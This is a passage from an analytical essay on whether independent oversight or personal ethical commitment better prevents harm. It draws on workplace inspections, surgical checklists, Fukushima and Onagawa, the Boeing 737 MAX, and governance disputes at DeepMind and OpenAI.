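Extra inspections have worked better in other settings. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible ones that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims by 26%.

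Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that he and his colleagues had measured injuries using insurance claims. Earlier researchers had often relied on employers' own injury logs, but inspectors tell employers to keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. The reduction in injuries lasted at least five years. They found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs or were more likely to close, which counts against the fear that outside checks must damage a business.

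Levine compared the study to a clinical trial and called such trials the "gold standard". The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as only moderate. The inspection agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it had chosen from, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. Some of these may have been on the list but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion over whom to visit. If inspectors tended to skip certain kinds of firm, the two groups would have differed from the start.

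The same researchers later studied a federal programme that avoided this problem because the government had kept records of the whole lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that serious injuries fell by 3% over four years at workplaces chosen for inspection, a result just short of statistical significance. This figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and, over the next three years, visited about a quarter of those not chosen. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented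 up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

Inspections therefore probably have a real but modest effect. These studies also do not show how inspections work. Levine mentions that an employer may repair a specific fault, learn something from the inspector, or pay more attention to safety afterwards. If greater attention is the main reason, inspections worked partly by strengthening commitment, and defenders of either structural reform or ethical commitment could cite the result as evidence.

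### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have tested what happens when an organisation adopts a safety rule without an outside inspector. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team reads some aloud before anaesthesia, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and raise any concerns. Like crew resource management, the checklist gives junior staff a moment when they are expected to speak.

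Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, measured outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Ontario later required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted one with the three months after.

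| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009) | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 11.0% before, 7.0% after |
| Ontario (2014) | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% before, 0.65% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, and the sample was large enough to rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the first study. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in more than nine out of ten operations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who helped found the study of patient safety, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". He thought staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The eight hospitals had local teams who trained their colleagues, and researchers watched the results, whereas many hospitals in Ontario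 had mainly a requirement to report.

The difference in results may not be entirely due to Ontario's staff. The study of eight hospitals had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care while researchers watched. Ontario's patients also faced less danger to begin with, so there was less to improve, and three months may have been too short for new habits to form.

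A Norwegian trial published by Haugen and colleagues in 2015 helps to choose between these explanations. After training, surgical departments at two hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, in random order. Complications fell from about 20% of operations to about 12%, though the trial did not show a clear effect on deaths. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a long programme of training and support. Deaths after surgery fell at those hospitals but not at others in the state. The 14 had volunteered, so their leaders may already have been keener on safety.

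The first study therefore probably exaggerated the benefit, but a checklist can help where people learn to use it. Ontario shows that an organisation can comply almost perfectly on paper and gain little, which is a warning to structural reformers who count adopted policies as progress. Training or observers in the operating theatre might have made the checklist more effective, so the result does not show that a lack of conviction was to blame. High-reliability researchers would expect an organisation to need both the rule and leaders who welcome its use.

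### A fine for late parents

A fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After a four-week count of late parents, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, then less than three dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level, while it changed little at the other four. Lateness stayed high after the six centres dropped the fine.

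The usual interpretation is that the fine displaced a moral motive. Parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a fine, they treated the extra time as a service they could buy. Removing the fine did not bring the guilt back. If this is right, a structural reform can damage an ethical commitment that was already working.

Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that did not involve a change in parents' morals. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. When the centre introduced a small fine, they learned that this was the worst consequence, and they would still have known this after the fine was removed. The data cannot show which of the two explanations is right, and with only ten centres in one city, a few unusual ones could have influenced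 the result.

Later researchers have mostly looked for the effect in other settings. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments and found that rewards and penalties often weakened moral motives but sometimes reinforced them. A payment can have the same effect as a fine. When economists asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby, about half said yes, but only a quarter did when offered compensation. By contrast, when Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge on plastic bags in 2002, their use fell by about 90%. The charge came with a publicity campaign, and shoppers seem to have taken it as a sign that using the bags was wrong, not as a fair price for polluting.

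How people interpret a penalty therefore matters as well as its size. Probably no mill owner in Gujarat saw losing his electricity as a fee for polluting, because he could not run the mill without it. A company is more likely to see a fine as a fee if it can pay it out of a few days' revenue, especially if it can also carry on with what it was doing.

### From frequent harms to rare disasters

Together, these results favour structural reform that changes who gains from telling the truth or removes pressure on decision-makers. They give little support to reform that only adds a rule. But each result, like Hausman's study of reactor sales, concerns harms that happen often enough to be counted.

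Researchers could not run a trial of this kind on disasters directly, because disasters are too rare. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a reform would halve it. If researchers followed ten companies with the reform and ten without it for ten years, they would expect half a disaster in the first group and one in the second. In just over half of such studies, the companies with the reform would have at least as many disasters as the others, even though the reform had halved their risk.

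Evidence about frequent harms has to stand in for evidence about rare ones, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest. An auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to soften the report, whether it covers dye in a river or an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. If anything, the temptation is greater when the harm is rare, because a false report will probably never come to light. The Gujarat reform depended on engineers being able to return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant by an agreed method. That is harder to copy in AI, where evaluators still disagree about how to measure many of the dangers they test for.

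The numbers themselves do not apply to AI organisations. A workplace inspector looks for known hazards such as an unguarded saw, so a 9% fall in injuries is almost no evidence about accidents that begin with a combination of faults nobody listed. One example is the March 2005 explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Slips and falls had become rarer while the equipment that contained flammable liquids deteriorated.

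## Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX, 2011 to 2024: formal oversight that did not hold

BP had relied on its own injury figures as evidence of safety. Boeing, which made the 737 MAX, and the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had the approval of government regulators that could ground the aircraft or close the plant. That approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both regulators had come to rely on the companies for much of what they knew.

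### A regulator inside the ministry

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut Fukushima Daiichi's connection to the grid. The three running reactors shut down, and diesel generators powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later a tsunami more than 13 metres high flooded the plant, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled most of the generators and switchboards, many of them in basements. Over the following days three reactor cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

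The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was a branch of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, so Japan still combined regulation and promotion, which the US Congress had separated in 1974. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry every few years, and few stayed long enough to master reactor engineering. After retirement, some senior officials took jobs with the utilities. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to check NISA's work, but it had a small staff and no enforcement powers.

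In 2000 the ministry sided with TEPCO over a whistleblower. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected the plant for General Electric, told the ministry in a letter that TEPCO had hidden damage to a reactor component, and officials gave TEPCO his name. NASA's reporting system for pilots was designed to prevent this kind of disclosure. The public did not learn of the falsified records until 2002. TEPCO's chairman and president then resigned, and their successors, who promised a more open company, were in charge when the tsunami warnings arrived.

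### The tsunami warnings

When TEPCO planned the plant in the 1960s, it expected waves of about 3 metres, based on a tsunami that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. It cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to reach solid rock and partly to make seawater cheaper to pump. In 2002 a government research body concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast, including off Fukushima. NISA staff asked TEPCO to calculate the consequences, but the company objected and NISA dropped the request. TEPCO instead used a civil engineering society's method and calculated a wave height of less than 6 metres. The society's tsunami committee included many utility employees.

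In 2008 TEPCO engineers used the 2002 forecast to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, sent the question back to the engineering society for further study, and the company built no new defences in the meantime. The next year Yukinobu Okamura, a seismologist on a NISA panel, objected that TEPCO's safety review had ignored a huge tsunami in the year 869. NISA accepted the review anyway. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

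Kroll and colleagues count Fukushima among the disasters whose hazards people knew about beforehand and did not act on. "Knew" is a little strong, since seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast. Japanese courts acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges did not think the forecast reliable enough to require the company to stop the reactors. But TEPCO had cheaper options, such as watertight doors and a generator on higher ground. In October 2012 the company admitted it had been afraid to strengthen its defences because doing so might alarm the public and help its opponents in court.

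Japan's parliament appointed a commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people. In July 2012 it blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". It meant that regulators and utilities had negotiated which rules the industry would accept, and that the regulators, who knew less, usually gave way. It did not allege bribery. Regulators decided, for example, that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all electric power, then asked the utilities to write the justification. American officials also briefed the regulator NISA on emergency equipment that US plants had to keep after the September 2001 attacks, but NISA did not tell the utilities. The commission thought this equipment might have prevented the accident.

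Kurokawa wrote in the English edition that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. If so, the character of the people in charge mattered little, but one of TEPCO's neighbours had acted differently.

### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, owned by Tohoku Electric Power, is about 60 kilometres nearer the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami there was also about 13 metres high. The site was 14.8 metres above the sea before the earthquake lowered it by about a metre, which left less than a metre to spare. All three reactors shut down safely. More than 300 people who had lost their homes took shelter inside the plant.

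Former colleagues credit Yanosuke Hirai, a civil engineer and former vice-president of the company who helped plan the site in the late 1960s. Others thought 12 metres would be high enough, but Hirai knew about the tsunami of 869 and insisted on 14.8. At 12 metres, the site would have been about two metres under water in 2011, after the ground had sunk. Hirai also wanted a water intake that would keep the pumps supplied when the sea drew back before a wave. Tatsuji Oshima, who worked with him, recalled that Hirai thought an engineer's responsibility went beyond meeting the regulations.

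This is unusually good evidence for ethical commitment, because the same national regulators oversaw both companies and had forced neither to build higher. It also shows how a committed person can make a decision last, because after Hirai died in 1986, no later manager could lower the ground to save money. Tohoku Electric also kept looking for evidence after his death. In the late 1980s its researchers dug for traces of the 869 tsunami, and the company raised its estimate of the largest likely wave from 3 metres to 9.

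The comparison still has weaknesses. Tohoku Electric served a coast where many people remembered the tsunami of 1933, while TEPCO's headquarters were in Tokyo. The sites also differed. TEPCO could save money by cutting down a bluff, and nobody knows whether Hirai's colleagues would have chosen a higher site over that saving. Onagawa was also lucky that one of its five power lines survived, while Fukushima Daiichi lost all of its outside power. Even so, seawater got into a basement at Onagawa and knocked out two of one reactor's three backup generators. Finally, Hirai's precautions are known because a tsunami tested them, and engineers elsewhere may have insisted on equally expensive precautions that no disaster has tested.

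Two other plants on the same coast help to separate these causes. Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, also belonged to TEPCO. The wave was lower there, one power line survived, and workers saved all four reactors by laying about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand. TEPCO's staff could therefore do excellent work when they had some electricity. The Tokai plant, further south, had a different owner. In 2007 the local prefecture published a forecast of a tsunami higher than the plant's defences, so the owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 wave reached 5.4 metres. The prefecture did not license reactors, but it published its forecast without first agreeing it with the industry.

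### How the 737 MAX's software gained authority

In late 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 that burned less fuel. A new design would have taken Boeing longer and cost more, so it responded by putting larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. In some steep manoeuvres the new engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It called the software the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

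The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) uses Boeing's emails and minutes to trace what happened next. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 of the aircraft on firm order, a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because emphasising that it was new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

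At that stage MCAS worked only at high speed, and two different kinds of sensor had to agree before it acted. In March 2016, after test flights showed poor handling at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the requirement that two sensors agree, and let the software move the stabiliser about four times as far. A single sensor on the side of the nose, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could now trigger it. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if that sensor failed. Hours after approving the change, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had timed the two steps deliberately.

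Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he was also unaware of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Teal said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. Boeing gave him stock options that year to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

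On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than twenty times. The pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, lost control, and all 189 people on board died. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to switch off a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

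### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. In 2019 it told Congress that doing this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. In earlier decades the agency chose individual engineers and dealt with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company select and supervise these employees itself. The employees, whom Boeing called authorised representatives, owed a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for pay and promotion.

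Several representatives saw the danger. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which the software worked against the pilot, a representative again raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, which Boeing's test pilots discounted. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone passed these concerns to the FAA. At least four representatives also knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. In 2017 another agreed to wait three years before fixing an alert that was meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed but was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet.

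These employees had enough commitment to notice a problem, and some of them raised it, but with colleagues who shared their deadline instead of with the agency they represented. Pressure may have been the reason. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution, though its most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own files.

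Most of this broke no rule. The committee concedes that the representatives did not always violate FAA regulations by staying silent, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the law.

FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787, and on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents did not believe that anyone would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them.

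Barkett and colleagues treat the MAX as a case of normalised deviance, like Challenger. The comparison is imperfect, because MCAS had no long run of lucky flights before the first fatal crash, and the Boeing employees who decided in 2013 not to describe it as new were thinking about cost. Their account fits the FAA better, because after decades of good experience with Boeing, officials gradually let trust replace verification. Boeing also reassured regulators by telling them that the system had performed well on a military tanker, as Kroll and colleagues describe. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one.

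### What Boeing changed, and the door plug

In 2019 Boeing's directors set up a safety committee and dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. That year the company also made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the business units, and created a safety organisation to review employees' concerns. It later added a formal system for finding and managing hazards. The safety organisation's first head, Beth Pasztor, had previously been in charge of the authorised representatives. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each representative, made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with them, and ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture.

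On 5 January 2024, while this review was under way, a door-sized panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet over Oregon. The seats next to the hole happened to be empty, and all 177 people on board survived. Boeing workers had opened the panel, called a door plug, so that others could repair some rivets, and had closed it without reinstalling the four bolts that secured it. Company rules required workers to record the removal, which would have triggered an inspection. Nobody did, so no inspector knew to check the panel. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its parts-removal procedure.

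The review panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. Its members included FAA officials and people from airlines, unions and other aerospace companies, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The FAA published the report, which contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Managers and employees gave the panel different accounts of the company's safety culture. Employees, including some who certified aircraft for the FAA, doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that frequent changes to safety training and procedures confused employees. The panel found no "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's descriptions, according to a passage quoted by NTD.

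The panel thought Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to interfere with the representatives, but managers could still punish them through their pay or their place in the order of layoffs. The panel's review went back to 2009, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*, so some of its evidence predates the reforms. But Congress ordered the interviews after the reorganisation, and they show that four years of new committees and reporting channels had not convinced many employees.

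Regulators became stricter after the door plug failed. The FAA limited 737 production to 38 a month, and Boeing replaced its chief executive again. In late 2025 the agency raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final safety approvals for new aircraft. FAA inspectors had been doing these approvals for the MAX since 2019. That November a federal judge dismissed the criminal case over the crashes at the government's request, under an agreement that committed Boeing to spend about $1.1 billion on penalties, compensation and compliance.

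In September 2025 the FAA also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations from September 2023 to February 2024. In one, a representative found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and an employee pressed the representative to approve it anyway to keep to the delivery schedule. Boeing takes in $3.1 million of revenue in less than half an hour, so it could easily treat the fine as the price of breaking the rules.

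### How an independent check decays

The regulators overseeing Fukushima and the 737 MAX kept their legal powers but gradually became less able to disagree with the companies. The loss of expertise probably did the most damage. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had a few dozen staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the agency's behalf. An official who cannot repeat a calculation has to ask the company whether it is right, and after years of satisfactory answers may stop asking. Past approvals also make it harder for a regulator to change course. If NISA had accepted the 2002 tsunami forecast, it would have had to explain why it had allowed the plant to run for years without protection against such a tsunami.

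Neither regulator was an independent check in the sense that matters here, because both depended on the producer for information and NISA's officials partly depended on the producer's goodwill for their careers. Outsiders could see this dependence in advance, which answers the objection that reformers can say the same about any check after it fails. Organisation charts showed NISA's place in the ministry. The US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's oversight of delegated certification in 2011 and again in 2015, before Boeing expanded MCAS's authority.

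In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the economy ministry and whose staff are restricted by law from returning to jobs that promote nuclear power. In 2020 the authority discovered that the owner of the Tsuruga plant had rewritten geological records. In November 2024 it refused to let one of the plant's reactors restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. This is evidence that the reform worked, although it is easier to refuse a restart when the reactor has been idle for 13 years. The government's return to nuclear power may test the authority harder. In February 2023 the authority approved new rules for reactors more than 60 years old by four votes to one, and a commissioner who voted in favour complained of being rushed by an outside deadline.

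AI companies begin closer to the end of this process. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier systems mainly by building them, so expertise collects inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind each year. A government can hire some of these people, but it has to match the companies' pay and keep their knowledge current after they leave. The FAA missed a change to one piece of software on the 737 despite having half a century of experience with the aircraft and rules it had written itself.

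## DeepMind and OpenAI, 2014 to 2025: governance promises under commercial pressure

The FAA had the legal power to ground the 737 MAX, but no agency had comparable power over the companies that set out in the 2010s to build AI as capable as people. Founders who worried about the technology therefore tried to create their own safeguards through contracts, charters and unusual boards, while raising very large sums from investors.

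### DeepMind's ethics board and Google's council

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. As a condition of the sale, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics and safety board to oversee how Google used their work. Google agreed but never published the members' names, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015. Elon Musk attended that meeting and helped found a competitor, OpenAI, that December.

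DeepMind's founders then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, closer to that of a non-profit, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because its founders had sold the company before securing the structure and had to ask the new owner for it. DeepMind had also lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company had waived a debt of £1.1 billion.

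On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April. The council had no power to stop a product, so dissolving it did little harm to safety. But Google's staff had overturned a governance decision in nine days, and OpenAI's staff would later overturn a much bigger one.

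### OpenAI's charter and its board

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit corporation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.

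Donations did not cover the cost of OpenAI's research, so in 2019 its directors moved the staff and the business into a for-profit company in which Microsoft could invest $1 billion. They capped investors' returns, with any surplus going to the nonprofit. On paper, the nonprofit's directors had full control of the company and chose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a notice in which OpenAI advised investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation".

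The Microsoft deal may already have weakened the charter. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, recalled that he put the promise to help a competitor at the top of a list of safety demands, and that Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. This account comes from a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei is not a neutral witness, because he left in 2020 to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Altman told the reporters he did not remember the confrontation that followed.

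### November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman chaired the board and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work for the company. On 17 November these three and Sutskever dismissed Altman in a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and said little more. Microsoft learned of the dismissal a few minutes before the announcement.

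The board had the authority to do this, but OpenAI's executives disputed whether it should. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This answer was defensible under the charter, but it offered nothing to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

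Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed the board to bring Altman back. On 19 November the directors instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after he had helped to dismiss Altman. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and of the four directors who had removed him only D'Angelo kept his seat.

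| Who | Formal power over OpenAI | Actual power in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's directors | Complete control, including the right to dismiss the chief executive | They could remove Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor |
| Microsoft | 49% of the company, but no seat on the board | It could hire the staff, and it supplied the computing power they needed |
| Other investors | None over the board | They could withhold money, including money for employees' shares |
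| Employees | None | They could leave together |

The employees had mixed motives. Many admired Altman, but they were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal led by Thrive that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" because they have strong reasons to put profit before the mission. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, so nobody knows how many would have left.

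The directors could not safely test the staff's threat to leave. Once Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his researchers, letting OpenAI collapse would no longer have stopped the work, because they would have continued it inside an ordinary company with no nonprofit above them. By giving way, the directors at least kept the nonprofit in control, though under new people. They lacked the leverage over OpenAI's staff that Admiral Rickover had over the Navy, which had to accept his holding up a submarine because it had nowhere else to get a reactor.

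### Trust or safety

Early reports described Altman's dismissal as a fight between cautious and commercial factions. The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. WilmerHale gave its findings to directors orally and produced no public report. Many current and former employees told the New Yorker that this lack of disclosure shocked them, and Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of Altman, calls the investigation "mostly fake".

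Trust and safety are closely linked, because part-time directors learn about a product's risks mainly from the chief executive. Fried and Reiter report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. According to the New Yorker, an employee also asked McCauley whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. If these accounts are right, the directors could reasonably conclude that they could not oversee safety while he ran the company, even if no particular product alarmed them.

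The directors did not explain this to the staff, who had to choose between a leader they knew and a short statement from a board most of them had never met. The NTSB persuades by publishing its reasons, whereas OpenAI's board could give orders but published almost no reasons for them. Toner and McCauley later argued in The Economist that AI companies should not govern themselves, because self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit.

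### The Superalignment team and the 2024 departures

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, a share potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reportedly told him that the promise had never been realistic.

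Leike also called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". It helped OpenAI keep people who cared about safety, but nobody outside management could check how much computing power the team received or make OpenAI keep the promise. Safety research and products competed directly for scarce computing power, and by the team members' account the products won easily.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, the same month. The Washington Post later reported that staff had to fit the safety tests into about a week and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, estimated in August that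 the number of staff working on AGI risks had fallen from about 30 to 16. Murati left in September.

Resignation is often the only protest open to an employee who has no authority to stop a project. It can alert outsiders, but it also leaves the company with fewer people who object. For a time OpenAI discouraged departing employees from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company asked them to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

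Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and that Altman had signed. OpenAI removed the terms and released former employees from them. Kokotajlo's refusal supports the case for ethical commitment, because he was prepared to lose the shares when no rule required it. But OpenAI changed its policy only after Vox published the documents, and few people could afford to take the same risk.

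### The restructuring of October 2025

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted more money than investors would provide under a cap on their returns. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made new funding conditional on an ordinary for-profit structure. In December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but lose control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that the plan left the nonprofit with philanthropic work that had no explicit connection to AI safety.

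Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, got OpenAI to abandon its plan to end nonprofit control. They could intervene because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice explains in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Jennings spent more than a year on the case with her own lawyers and financial advisers.

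They let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and staff own 47%. OpenAI removed the cap on returns but accepted conditions, most of which appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
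- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
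- Within a year, at least one other current Foundation director must also serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.

The best evidence for structural reform in OpenAI's history is that the founders' choice of a nonprofit in 2015 gave public officials power over the company that they would not have had over an ordinary start-up. Ten years later, the officials used that power to stop OpenAI's leaders from ending the nonprofit's control.

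But the memorandum leaves several judgements to the people it is meant to restrain. The company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train directors who sit on both boards on where their loyalties lie. The Foundation also profits when products sell, through a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. Even the attorney general had mixed interests, since the memorandum's first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. This recalls the Atomic Energy Commission's double duty to promote an industry and police it.

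### Who can stop a release

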